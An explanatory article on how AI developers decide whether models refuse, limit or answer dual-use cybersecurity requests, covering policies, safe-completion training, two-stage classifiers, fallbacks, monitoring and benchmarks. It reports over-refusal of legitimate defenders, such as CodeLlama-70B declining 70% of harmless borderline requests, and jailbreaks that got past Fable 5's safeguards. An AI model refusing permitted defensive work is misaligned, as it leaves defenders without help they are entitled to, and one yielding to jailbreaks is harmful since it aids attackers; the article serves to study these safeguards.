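# How large language models respond to requests for attack examples and defensive security advice

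## Why do attack and defence requests look alike?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that writes text, including computer code, in reply to a written request. People who protect computer systems use these models to read suspicious files, check software for flaws and draft warnings to colleagues. People who break into systems use them too. Both groups ask for attack examples, such as a fraudulent email or code that triggers a flaw, and both ask how particular defences work. The companies that develop the models must decide whether a model should answer each request in full, in part or not at all, and they often have little to go on except the words of the request.

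The wording of a request often doesn't show whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* attributes this to the fact that defensive and offensive work often rely on the same underlying knowledge. A request is dual-use when its answer would help both a defender and an attacker. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could be the first step towards repairing the code or breaking into a system that runs it.

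### The basic vocabulary

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or configuration that someone can use to break security. For example, an online shop might show an order page to anyone who enters the order number, without checking whose order it is. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to do something the owner did not permit, such as a script that collects the addresses of the shop's other customers. A proof of concept is a minimal demonstration that the vulnerability is real. The shop's tester could create two test accounts and show that one can open the other's order. After the programmers install a patch, a repair to the software, the tester repeats the demonstration to see whether it fails.

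Malware is software that does something unauthorised on the machine that runs it, like a free game that copies the player's saved passwords. Ransomware is malware that locks the victim's files until the victim pays. Phishing uses messages from a false sender, such as a text about an undelivered parcel that asks for card details, to obtain sensitive information. The *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards agency, also covers penetration testing, in which evaluators mimic real attacks to find ways round a system's security. These evaluators often use the same tools as actual attackers.

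Some organisations go further and hire a team to attack them. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* defines a red team as a group authorised to imitate an adversary, and a blue team as the group that defends against it. A bank might pay a security firm to act as the red team and try to reach its payroll records, while the bank's own staff try to notice and stop the attempt. The firm's purpose is defensive, but many of its requests to a language model would be for attack material.

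### One defender's working day

A hypothetical analyst on a hospital's blue team might routinely review code, sort reported vulnerabilities, analyse malware, design detection methods and check patches. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* lists these tasks among legitimate defensive work.

The day starts with a file that a nurse opened by mistake. The analyst gives the model the relevant code and asks what it does and how it starts again after the computer restarts, which security staff call persistence. From the answer, the analyst learns where to look on the hospital's other machines. Someone who writes malware would want the same explanation, because it describes a method that has just worked on a real target. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same case. It points out that a defender who asks "how does this persistence mechanism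 work?" uses the same words as an attacker and differs only in intent.

Later in the morning, an outside researcher reports a vulnerability in the hospital's appointment system. Taking the system offline would disrupt the clinics, so the analyst wants to check the report first and asks for a proof of concept. This is a harder case than the malware sample, because the code that confirms the flaw also shows an attacker how to reach it and may need only modest work to become a usable exploit. TechTarget's *proof of concept (PoC) exploit* describes such code as non-harmful in itself, but warns that publishing it before a patch exists gives attackers a blueprint and time to use it.

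Security researchers argued about how much to reveal about software flaws long before language models could write code. CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of newly found flaws, describes several positions in *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*. Under "no disclosure", everyone who knows about a flaw keeps it private. Under "limited disclosure", the finder publishes some information but withholds proof-of-concept code or other technical details to slow attackers down until users have a fix. Similarly, the harm reduction principle in CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell* is that defenders should be able to act without attackers gaining more of an advantage. A model that explains a flaw and how to repair it, but leaves out the working code, comes close to limited disclosure.

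After lunch, the analyst asks the model for a rule that raises an alarm when this morning's malware leaves its attack signature in the hospital's logs. CISA's *Explore Terms*, a glossary from the US cybersecurity agency, defines an attack signature as a distinctive pattern that defenders can search for. An attacker who reads the rule learns which of the malware's traits to change. The rule helps an attacker less than the proof of concept does, because the attacker has to know or guess that the target uses it.

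For the last task, next week's staff training, the analyst wants a sample phishing email that looks like a notice from the payroll office, so that staff can practise spotting one. Of the four tasks, the attack and defence uses are closest in this one. A persuasive training sample is a phishing email, and it is harmless because of who sends it and where its link leads, neither of which the model can see. A list of warning signs, or a sample with obvious faults, would meet some of the training need and help an attacker much less.

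### From plain defence to overt harm

Security requests fall on a spectrum, which *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with four versions of one request. The first is to scan a private codebase for syntax errors, which has no offensive use. The second is to scan it for common security vulnerabilities, which could help an attacker find something to exploit but supplies only a small part of an attack. The third adds writing an exploit for whatever the scan finds, so the model does the main technical work. The fourth adds finding targets on the internet and running the exploit against them, so the model carries out most of an attack from beginning to end.

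With each step, the model carries out a larger share of the attack. Linder and colleagues rate that share separately from the harm the attack could do and the benefit to defenders, and any one of the three can change without the others. They give their highest rating for defensive benefit to configuring firewalls (filters that control which traffic may enter or leave a network) and other security equipment across an organisation, and their lowest to a script that encrypts the system files of somebody else's computer.

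Developers have to draw the line by sorting requests into categories. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published four categories for its Claude Fable 5 model and stated what it intends its automated filters to do in each.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Setting up a firewall, analysing logs, taking malware apart to understand it, training staff | Allow |
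| Low-risk dual use | Listing publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss | Block until better controls can limit access to known legitimate users |
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, developing or debugging malware, evading security software | Block |

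The purpose of a request hardly matters at the benign end, because an attacker gains so little from the answer, but it matters a great deal in the high-risk category. Anthropic notes that developing an exploit is part of a normal security assessment, and that whether it is legitimate or harmful depends on who does the work and under what authority. The company places actions in the prohibited category if they help attackers far more than they help defenders, but it acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of them, including evasion of security software.

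The hospital analyst's tasks fall into several categories. Taking malware apart is benign, debugging it is prohibited, and a question about why one part of a sample fails to run could be either. Fixing a known vulnerability is benign, writing an exploit for it is high-risk, and a proof of concept falls somewhere between the two. Staff training is benign, but phishing that delivers malware is prohibited. A fraudulent email that carries no malware falls outside these filters, though others may apply.

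The same request can also change risk category over time. Anthropic treats the search for vulnerabilities as low-risk when other available tools would find the same ones and as high-risk when they would not, so the boundary shifts whenever a competitor releases a stronger model. This seems a sensible way to measure what an attacker gains, but it means that neither the user nor the model can always tell from the request alone which category it falls into.

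### Four possible outcomes

"Refused" and "answered" are too coarse to describe how models respond to such requests. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four outcomes and illustrates them with a question from a public security forum. A website owner has noticed that the server limits how fast anyone can try to log in, and wants to know how to test attempts from several sources at once.

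In a refusal, the model itself declines and gives no meaningful help with the test. In bounded assistance, it gives a useful answer but deliberately leaves out the operational part. For example, it might suggest ways to test the login page that don't try to get round the limit. In compliance, the model provides everything material that the owner asked for, which here is working guidance for a test from many sources. In a provider block, the service stops the exchange and no answer from the model arrives.

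The first three outcomes come from the model itself. Developers shape its behaviour through safety tuning, the training that teaches it which requests to refuse, limit or answer. A provider block comes from outside the model, typically from a safety classifier, an automated system that checks requests and outputs and can block the exchange. A refusal and a block may have the same effect for the user, but mistakes in them have to be corrected in different systems.

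Yang and colleagues classify answers by how much help they give, regardless of tone. Full instructions count as compliance even when they come with a stern warning, and a friendly reply that offers only general concepts counts as bounded assistance. The researchers put 50 ambiguous requests to each of eight models and got 400 results: 301 cases of compliance, 76 of bounded assistance, 14 provider blocks and 9 refusals. The user got less than the full answer in 99 cases, and a count of refusals alone would have included only 9 of them.

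### Two errors that pull against each other

The three security experts on the team judged the login question high-risk and thought a model should refuse it, although the user had described the site as their own. The text of the request doesn't show whether that was true, since an attacker can just as easily claim to own a site. A model that refuses may therefore turn away an owner trying to protect their website, while one that complies may help an intruder.

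Any policy on requests for attack examples or defensive advice can fail in two ways. The first is helping an attacker, which happens when the safeguards misjudge a request or when the attacker uses a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to give what its safeguards should withhold. The second is false refusal, which happens when the model or the service refuses a request that the policy was meant to allow. Campbell and colleagues describe jailbreak success and the refusal of defenders as opposite failures of the same trade-off.

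A classifier that misses fewer attackers tends to block more defenders, and vice versa. Suppose, using invented figures, that 980 defenders and 20 attackers ask about login limits, and a classifier blocks requests whose suspicion score is above a threshold. At one threshold, it blocks 12 attackers and 40 defenders. If the developer lowers the threshold to stop more attackers, it blocks 18 attackers and 200 defenders, which is six more attackers and 160 more defenders. The further the developer lowers the threshold, the more defenders the classifier blocks for each additional attacker, because the attackers who still get through are the ones whose requests look most like a defender's.

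In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic explains that it sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin, so as to miss fewer harmful ones. For Fable 5, it made this margin much larger than at any earlier launch, knowing that the extra false refusals would frustrate users.

Reducing one error increases the other only while the ability to tell the two groups apart stays fixed. Better judgement about the content of a request can reduce both errors, and so can information from outside the conversation, such as proof that the user works in security. Current models have some room to improve their judgement. Linder and colleagues found two requests for identical actions, with different introductory wording, where three leading models refused one and complied with the other. Under any policy that considers only what the user wants done, at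 least one of those decisions must be wrong, and changing the threshold for refusal would not fix it.

Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Linder and colleagues argue that defensive help benefits a large number of legitimate users a little each, while a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of all harm. False refusals are therefore frequent but usually do little harm. Helping an attacker usually does little harm too, since most attacks achieve little, but occasionally it may do a great deal. Two developers could agree on every figure in the calculation above and still choose different thresholds because they disagree about how much weight to give that rare case.

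## How do developers make a model refuse, limit or answer?

Developers apply their chosen threshold in several layers. They write a policy on what the model should refuse, limit or answer, and teach it to the model through safety tuning. Safety classifiers screen each exchange, and a blocked request may go to a weaker model instead. Afterwards, monitoring systems look for patterns across many requests from the same account. At Anthropic, one team develops policies, influences training, tests models for harmful outputs and enforces the policies in real time.

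| Layer | What it acts on | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | The design of the other layers | No outcome of its own |
| Safety tuning | The model's own reply | Refusal, bounded assistance or compliance |
| Safety classifiers | The request and the reply | Provider block, when they flag the exchange |
| Fallback | A request that a classifier has blocked | A reply from a weaker model |
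| Later monitoring | An account's requests over time | A warning or loss of access |

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Safety tuning is the only safeguard included in the download. The other safeguards run on the developer's servers, so they work only when people use the model through the developer.

### Writing the policy

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes how the company changed its policy on wrongdoing. The old policy required the model to refuse requests for advice or instructions for a crime, or for anything that closely resembled them. The researchers consider this appropriate for early models such as the first GPT-4, but too blunt for later ones that can make finer distinctions.

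The new policy restricts replies that would make a harmful act materially easier. Step-by-step guidance and help with troubleshooting can fall under this restriction, while a general overview usually does not. For example, the model may describe common car theft methods, but only in broad terms. If the user states an intention to cause harm, the model should refuse even information that it would give to anyone else. The model no longer has to guess intent from neutral wording.

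Anthropic's policy for Claude Fable 5 sorts requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign, based first on the action the user wants done. For example, sabotaging a power or water supply through its computers is prohibited. Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws, and security tests of industrial control systems are high-risk. Testing encryption protocols for research is low-risk, while responding to a break-in and asking about historical vulnerabilities are benign.

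Anthropic intends to allow reverse engineering, or taking malware apart, but to block penetration testing, although both are common defensive jobs. This is probably because reverse engineering explains an attack that somebody else has already built, whereas a penetration test produces a way into a system. Anthropic reasons similarly about vulnerabilities. It argues that defenders gain more than attackers when someone finds and responsibly discloses a flaw, but it blocks the automatic generation of exploits because attackers can sometimes build them from a public report or a patch.

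Anthropic blocks fewer kinds of request on its less capable models. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, a help page from mid-2026, lists only prohibited and high-risk requests as ones to block. An administrator who wants to list a hospital's publicly accessible systems could therefore expect an answer from Opus, but Fable 5 might block the request.

A published category describes how a developer intends a model to behave, and its actual behaviour can differ. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page from October 2026, warns that the classifiers on generally available models may interrupt malware analysis. A newer version of the page lists malware analysis among the tasks that verified security professionals can do with fewer interruptions. Both versions cover later models than Fable 5, and "analysis" may include more than reverse engineering. Even so, a defender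 can't assume that a task will go through just because Anthropic has called it benign.

### Training a model to refuse

A policy has no effect on a model until developers train the model to follow it. In refusal training, they show the model acceptable and unacceptable requests and reward it for complying with the former and declining the latter. The model learns to tell the two kinds of request apart, but it learns much less about which parts of an answer would be dangerous.

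Yuan and colleagues illustrate the weakness with o3, an OpenAI model trained in this way. They asked it twice for the same hazardous technical details about pyrotechnics. The model answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the wording hinted slightly more at a harmful purpose. Linder and colleagues found the same kind of inconsistency in cybersecurity requests. In both cases, the model's reply depended on what the wording implied about the user, although the information or action requested was equally dangerous either way.

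Refusal training also gives policy writers two poor options on dual-use subjects. They can tell the model to refuse a whole topic, which turns away students and defenders, or they can allow the topic and risk a fully detailed answer. The hospital analyst who asks about a flaw in the appointment system needs a response between refusal and full detail, which a model with only those two responses can't provide.

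### Safe completions

OpenAI's alternative, first used in GPT-5, is to train the model on the safety of its output. The training has two stages. In the first, the researchers add the relevant policy to a request, tell a model to consult it, and record the model's reasoning and answer. They discard examples with unsafe answers, remove the policy from the rest, and train the new model on them so that it learns to apply the policy without being shown it.

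The model learns three kinds of reply from these examples. It answers harmless requests directly. For restricted subjects, it gives limited, high-level help, called a safe completion. If it can't safely meet any part of the request, it refuses, briefly explains why and suggests something else. When GPT-5 received the neutral version of the pyrotechnics request, it withheld the technical values, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for the user's supplier.

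The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives a score for each and gradually shifts towards the kinds that score well. OpenAI scores each answer for helpfulness, *h*, and safety, *s*, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

*r* = *h* × *s*

The safety score is 1 for an answer that fully follows the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and between 0 and 1 for a borderline case. An answer can earn its helpfulness score directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives.

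Suppose the hospital analyst asks for code that demonstrates a flaw, and the policy allows an explanation but not a working exploit. The invented scores below show how four possible replies might compare.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working exploit | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| An explanation of the flaw and its repair | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
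| The same explanation with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The explanation's reward is seven times that of the bare refusal, so training strongly encourages the model to find a safe way to help. Multiplying the two scores also gives the working exploit a reward of zero. If OpenAI added the scores instead, the exploit would get 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1, so training would barely favor the refusal.

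The last row shows a weakness in the formula. A reply that slightly breaks the policy can score higher than one that fully obeys it if its extra detail is helpful enough. Whether this happens depends largely on how sharply the safety score falls for borderline answers.

### What safe completions achieved

Yuan and colleagues ran two comparisons. They first compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, which they had trained to differ only in their safety training. They then compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. The second comparison is closer to what users experience, but o3 and GPT-5 Thinking differ in many other ways, so any improvement can't be attributed entirely to safety training.

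The test used about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT traffic. More than half were about wrongdoing, a category that includes cybersecurity. Each model answered each request four times. An automated grader sorted the requests into benign, dual-use and malicious, marked each answer as safe or unsafe, and rated the safe answers for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

In the controlled comparison, safe completions made answers to dual-use requests safer and slightly more helpful, while overall safety on benign and malicious requests stayed about the same. On malicious requests about wrongdoing, however, the model trained on safe completions was slightly less safe than the one trained to refuse. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor. The reward formula tolerates small violations, so it could have caused them, but the experiment doesn't establish that it did. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe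 answers more often than o3 did, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones.

Helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than a point on the four-point scale. This is partly because of how refusals are scored. A bare refusal scores 1, one that adds safety information scores 2, and one that offers concrete alternatives can score 3. The smaller gain on dual-use requests matters more for defenders.

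The researchers also measured how harmful the remaining unsafe answers were. On 620 requests about dangerous biology, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. A model that has learned to leave out operational detail may still omit some of it when it misjudges a request.

Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, reached similar conclusions on 2,000 requests about wrongdoing. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of cases and the other more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied. This makes it less likely that the automated grader's ratings merely reflected OpenAI's preferences. But the evidence comes from OpenAI, which developed the method, and includes no separate result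 for cybersecurity, where intent can be especially hard to judge. Yuan and colleagues give "exploit this buffer overflow", a request to attack a common type of memory flaw, as an example on which people might disagree.

Later research has kept moving away from the bare refusal, though not always in OpenAI's direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes training methods that reward explanations and safer alternatives. It also describes SafeSteer, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it writes to push the reply towards safe content. *ALTSTEER* itself keeps the boundary between requests the model refuses and those it answers, and aims to make the refusals more constructive. A developer who worries that partial answers reveal too much might prefer this approach, but a defender would get less help with the original task.

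Judging each answer separately leaves another gap, because several harmless answers can be harmful in combination. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports some progress on this. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 but has fewer filters and is offered to a small group of vetted partners. In one test, a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one by one, and Mythos 5 declined the later requests because of what its earlier answers had supplied. Reviewers also found that it sometimes gave more technical detail than necessary at the start of a conversation, before the user's purpose was clear.

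Without the classifiers, Mythos 5 declined only 0.03% of benign requests on sensitive subjects in a test that covered 16 policy areas and seven languages. Most of the false refusals that Anthropic warned Fable 5's users about therefore probably come from the classifiers.

### Classifiers in two stages

Safety tuning is inherently vulnerable to jailbreaks because they manipulate the same model that has to recognise them. A classifier is a separate system, so an attacker has to get past it as well as the model.

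Anthropic's current design grew out of earlier classifiers that dealt mainly with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. To train them, the company wrote a list of rules on allowed and forbidden content, which it calls a constitution, and generated artificial examples from it. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that these earlier classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and led the system to refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

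These classifiers judged requests and replies separately, and attackers found ways to make each look harmless by itself. Anthropic then built a classifier that reads the two together. It cut successful jailbreaks by more than half in tests with human attackers, but needed 50% more computing power. Most exchanges have nothing to do with weapons or hacking, so Anthropic added a first check that needs less computing power, to avoid inspecting every exchange closely.

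Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards follow this two-stage design. The first stage is a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Because the model already computes these numbers, the probe adds very little computation and can screen all traffic. If the probe flags an exchange, a separate language model, trained as a classifier, examines it in the second stage. The system then uses the outputs of both classifiers to determine whether to block the exchange.

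A false alarm from the probe uses some computing time, but the user still gets an answer if the second stage clears the exchange. Anthropic can therefore make the probe very sensitive. High sensitivity is necessary because an exchange that the probe misses never reaches the second stage. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the research paper on the design, reports that the full system uses a fortieth as much computation as the classifier that reads every exchange closely.

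To train the cybersecurity version, Anthropic collected exchanges that broke its rules and added variations that imitated the jailbreaks it feared most. It also used automated attackers to produce new examples. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses software tools over many steps, because these make large-scale abuse possible. In a test of exploit development, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. So a block can come well after the work has begun, which limits what an attacker gets but may also leave a defender with unfinished work.

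A model's resistance to known jailbreaks is weak evidence that it will resist a skilled team with a new one. One outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful single-turn requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, developed its own jailbreak for single requests within a few hours. About two days later, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, though not reliably through a long one. The institute warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models.

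### The safety margin

Attacks like these are one reason for the safety margin. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers gets answers only to requests inside the margin, which are probably harmless and give an attacker little. It has to get much further to obtain help with exploit development or ransomware. Anthropic classed the bypass that led to the June 2026 dispute over Fable 5 as one of these minor jailbreaks. It still trained a new classifier to block the technique, although this meant flagging more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

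A developer can use a wide margin temporarily, until it has a more accurate classifier. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked, because Anthropic didn't want to delay the model while it refined the filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains how the company later narrowed the block. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests triggered the filter, while the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research.

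Part of the original margin therefore resulted from launching early. Cybersecurity requests may be harder to sort so cleanly because attack and defence requests look so alike. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September update, Claude Fable 5.1, reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but the company kept a wide margin because the new model was better at hacking.

### Why most blocks can be mistakes

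When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its classifier blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 4% of the rest. It blocks 990 harmful requests and 39,960 harmless ones, so only 2.4% of the requests it blocks are harmful.

The filter wrongly blocks only a small fraction of harmless requests, but there are 999 harmless requests for every harmful one. When the share of harmful requests (the base rate) is this low, a small change in the false-block rate has a large effect on how many harmless requests the filter blocks.

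| Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 990 | 39,960 | 2.4% |
| 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.05% | 990 | About 500 | 66% |

A second stage can lower the false-block rate. If it cleared three-quarters of the harmless requests that the probe had flagged and blocked all the harmful ones, the rate would fall from 4% to 1%, but more than nine in ten blocks would still be mistakes.

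Anthropic measured the 0.05% rate in the last row on harmless requests during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, using the newer version of its weapons classifiers. That rate would be hard to match with a cybersecurity filter, because ordinary programming resembles hacking far more often than ordinary conversation resembles weapons research. Harmful requests may be rarer or more common than one in a thousand. If they were ten times rarer, only about 0.25% of blocks at the 4% rate would be correct.

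When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a mistaken block. The figure also covers biology and other subjects, and it is measured per session, which can contain many requests.

Here too, "harmless" can mean that a request does no harm or that the policy allows it. A penetration tester with a signed contract does no harm, but Anthropic intends to block the tester's requests. Because the policy calls for these blocks, better classifiers alone wouldn't remove them. Anthropic would have to change the policy or find out who the tester is.

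### Falling back to a weaker model

A mistaken block disrupts the user's work less if another model answers. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request in Anthropic's own apps, the system sends it to the latest Claude Opus model (Opus 4.8 at launch) and tells the user. Software developers who use Fable 5 through the API, which lets their programs call the model, get no fallback by default. They receive a notice that gives the category of the block, and they can set up a fallback themselves. The same request may therefore produce an answer in the app and a provider block in a company's own software.

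The arrangement works because the two models differ most in the abilities that worry Anthropic. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of attempts, while Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. For everyday tasks such as configuring a firewall or reviewing a log, the weaker model may be nearly as useful. Anthropic found that the classifiers triggered consistently across its tests of hacking ability, and concluded that Fable 5 gave attackers no more help than Opus 4.8.

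Opus may also refuse a request that falls back to it. It has its own safety tuning and filters, and the filters block high-risk requests by default, so they should also stop a request for an exploit. Anthropic directs professionals who need this kind of help to apply for verified access. Opus is much more likely to answer a low-risk request that Fable 5 blocked as part of its safety margin.

OpenAI leaves more of the decision to the user than Anthropic does. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that an automated check may delay a reply. If the system judges the reply safe, the user receives it; otherwise the content may not appear. An earlier version of the page described a notice that let users retry with a faster, less capable model. This resembles Anthropic's fallback, except that OpenAI's users had to choose the switch themselves.

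When a request fails, OpenAI also advises the user to narrow it, state a defensive goal and leave out exploit details that the goal doesn't require. It adds that rewording a request doesn't change whether it is allowed. Following this advice may correct a false refusal for an honest user, but an attacker can follow it too, so the check can't safely give much weight to a stated defensive purpose. Leaving out unnecessary exploit details is more useful than stating a purpose, because it changes what the model has to supply.

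### Monitoring after the exchange

Some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. An attacker might ask for one small component each day, with no single request triggering a classifier. Anthropic analyses patterns of misuse after the event. It requires members of its verification programme to let it retain their data for this analysis, though some organisations are exempt.

According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, developers who use the company's most capable cybersecurity models through the API may temporarily lose access if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. For customers with an agreement that OpenAI won't retain their data, it also blocks individual requests, sometimes after part of the answer has appeared. In more general guidance for developers, OpenAI warns that it may completely block a user when it is highly confident of a violation.

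Suspending access is a heavier penalty than refusing one request, and it can affect people who did nothing suspicious. If a company doesn't give OpenAI a separate identifier for each user, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation. If the company does provide identifiers, OpenAI can suspend just the user concerned, after human review and warnings. OpenAI acknowledges that its systems may flag legitimate security work. Customers who can't wait for a seven-day restriction to end can contact support.

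People who do a lot of security work are the most likely to be flagged by mistake. If each harmless request had an independent 1% chance of being flagged (an invented rate), someone who sent 100 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one flag. A hospital analyst's risk would probably be higher, because malware samples and vulnerability reports look more suspicious than most of what other people send.

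## How is a model's response measured?

To find out how often the safeguards make each kind of mistake, researchers send a model one set of requests that it should refuse and another that it should answer. They then calculate two rates:

*harmful compliance rate* = harmful requests that the model complies with ÷ all harmful requests

*false refusal rate* = allowed requests that the model or service refuses ÷ all allowed requests

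Lower is better for both the harmful compliance rate and the false refusal rate, but a useless model can look perfect if only one is measured. A model that refuses every request has a harmful compliance rate of 0%, and one that answers every request has a false refusal rate of 0%.

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) calculates a score called refusal quality by adding the share of allowed requests that a model complies with to the share of harmful requests that it refuses, then subtracting 1. A perfect model scores 1, while a model that refuses everything, answers everything or decides by tossing a coin scores 0. The score therefore measures how well a model tells the two kinds of request apart, but it doesn't show which kind of mistake the model makes. Two models in the study scored 0.555 and 0.554, although one of them complied with more requests of both kinds.

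Both rates also depend on which requests the researchers count as allowed. Saebo and colleagues took 430 known vulnerabilities and wrote three requests for each: find and explain the flaw, write a proof of concept, and write a working exploit. They always allow the explanation and never the exploit. Three security experts rated each proof of concept from 1 to 4 by how close it would bring an attacker to a working attack, and users of the test can choose the highest rating to allow. The table shows how this choice affects a model that explains every flaw and refuses everything else.

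| Proofs of concept allowed | Allowed requests | Allowed requests refused | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 430 | 0 | 0% |
| Ratings 1 and 2 | 587 | 157 | 27% |
| All | 860 | 430 | 50% |

The model behaves identically in all three rows. A false refusal rate measures how far a model departs from a particular policy, so a rate published without its policy means little. Under the middle policy, which Saebo and colleagues use for their main results, this crude rule scores 0.733 for refusal quality. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came closest, with 0.724. A model can evidently score quite well without judging individual proofs of concept.

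### CyberSecEval and the trade-off plot

In December 2023, Meta, which develops the Llama models, published an early test of this kind in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023). The test is based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' techniques by purpose, such as finding targets or avoiding detection. Security engineers wrote three kinds of sentence fragment: an opening such as "As a security analyst", a phrase describing the help wanted, and a technique from the catalogue. They joined the fragments in every combination and used a language model to make the results more varied. The final test had 1,000 requests, 100 for each of ten categories in the catalogue.

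Each model answered each request three times. A program first searched the answers for phrases typical of a refusal. If it found none, one language model explained what the answer would mean for an attack, and a second judged whether the answer was malicious. The seven models, from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families, complied with 52% of the requests on average. They refused most often when a request was about avoiding detection or running an attacker's code, and complied most often when it was about finding and surveying targets.

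Bhatt and colleagues checked 465 of the automated judgements by hand. Of the answers the system marked as helpful to an attacker, 94% were helpful (its precision). The system found 84% of all the helpful answers (its recall). It missed helpful answers more often than it wrongly flagged unhelpful ones, so the 52% is probably too low. Correcting for both errors gives about 58% (52 × 0.94 ÷ 0.84).

The requests are a bigger problem. The researchers set out to test openly malicious requests, but in many of their requests the user claims to be a researcher or security tester, and some ask for a harmless example. Under a policy that allows testers to scan a network, some of the 52% would be correct answers.

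*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, April 2024) added a set of "borderline" requests to measure false refusals. These requests look as if they could be malicious but are harmless, and they cover a wide range of security topics, including defence. The researchers plotted each model on a graph, with how often it declined to help with attacks on the horizontal axis and its false refusal rate on the vertical axis. The best position was the lower right corner. A model that refused everything would be at the upper right, and one that answered everything would be at the lower left.

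Several models had false refusal rates below 15%, and many of the models tested still declined most attack requests. CodeLlama-70B, a Meta model for programmers, refused 70% of the borderline requests, which showed that it had become much too likely to refuse harmless security questions. Its results on the attack requests alone had looked like a success, because it declined far more of them than earlier Code Llama models and came close to the other leading models.

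Average compliance with the attack requests fell from 52% in the first round to 28% in the second. Bhatt and colleagues took this as a sign that developers had begun to train their models against such requests. The second round tested a partly different group of models, including Llama 3 and Google's Gemini Pro, so the fall reflects a change across the industry, not in any single model. All these scores are for models from 2023 and 2024 and don't show how current models would respond. Meta still includes both tests in CyberSecEval 4.

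General tests of over-refusal apply the same idea outside security. *XSTest* (2023) found that several leading models of the time refused many safe requests that superficially resembled unsafe ones, apparently because the models were over-sensitive to particular words. A programmer who asks how to "kill" a process, the ordinary term for stopping a program, might get such a refusal. *OR-Bench* (2024) generates requests of this sort automatically and in large numbers. One of its examples of a borderline request that a model should answer is a shop owner asking which shoplifting methods to look out for. These tests are good at catching models that react to alarming words, but they are less informative about requests like the hospital analyst's, where the answer itself would be useful to an attacker.

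### Patterns, judges and experts

The simplest way to grade an answer is to search it for phrases such as "I can't help with that". This is fast and gives the same result every time, but it misses unusually worded refusals and can count an apology followed by full instructions as a refusal. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) cautions that a low keyword-based refusal rate does not imply an equally high rate of successful harmful answers, since an answer without a refusal phrase may still be vague, irrelevant or wrong.

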